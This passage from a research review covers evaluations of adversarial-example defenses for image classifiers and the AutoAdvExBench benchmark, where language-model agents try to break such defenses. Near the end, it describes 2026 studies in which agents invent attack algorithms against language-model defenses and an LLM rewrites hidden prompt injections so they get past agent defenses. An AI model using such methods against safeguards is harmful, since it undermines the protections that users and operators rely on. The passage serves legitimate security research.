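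The attack on G@0.2 had clearly stopped too early. With only 20 pages, the 95% interval for G@0.2's loss runs from 2.5 to 30 points. Using eight draws per step instead of two made no further difference to G@0.2, so the original attack had needed more steps or a fresh start rather than more averaging. The extra steps and fresh start were added together, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

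The 15 points can't simply be subtracted from the main result of 50.8%. Accuracy after 60 steps was far higher on the 20 pages than on the full set, so the check must have used pages that were harder to attack or counted fewer perturbations per page. Still, the main figure for G@0.2 is probably too high, and its gap of about 7 points to DC-4 may be partly due to stopping the attack too early.

Lin and colleagues also varied the budget on 10 pages. Accuracy stayed between 70% and 80% from 8/255 to 24/255, then fell to 30% for DC-4 and 35% for G@0.2 at 128/255. The fall at the largest budget suggests that the gradients are somewhat useful, but 10 pages are too few to rule out milder masking. Rescoring the main attack's results with 32 new draws changed them by at most 2.6 points, so they did not depend on lucky draws.

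### Handing the work to AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defenses they studied. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents built on large language models could automate these attacks. Their benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from published research and 24 rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyze.

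The agent receives a defense's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must alter the images to fool the defense. An attack succeeds if it lowers the defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images. The agent works through four tasks: run the defense on an image, make the defense differentiable, take one FGSM step to test the gradient, and extend this to PGD.

The July 2025 conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), adds results for a newer model and for several agents combined:

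| Agent | Rewritten defenses | Original research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the first version of the paper, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of the 51 original implementations correctly, made 22 differentiable, and succeeded with FGSM on 13 and with PGD on 11. Much of the difficulty therefore came before any attack began. None of the models tested for that version of the paper broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, largely because they kept calling functions that the old TensorFlow lacks.

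Other failures came from the gradient. In one case, the agent wrapped a non-differentiable operation in code that used the sum of the input pixels as its gradient. The code ran without an error but gave the attack no useful direction. When the real gradient was misleading, the agent never found the right fix. Against "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", the best attack lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%, although Zhang and colleagues used standard techniques to reduce the accuracy of their own copy of the defense to about 11%.

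A perfect agent would probably not score 100% on this benchmark, because some of the 51 implementations are adversarially trained networks that keep more than half of their accuracy under the best known attacks. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

Automated attacks in 2026 have made more progress against defenses for language models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new attack algorithms, and the best outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) used a language model to rewrite malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. The rewritten instructions got past four of the five defenses that had almost completely stopped a fixed set.

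It is unclear how well this carries over to image defenses. The agents in *Claudini* started with a library of working attacks and a script that scored each new one, whereas the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* often failed before they had a working attack to improve.
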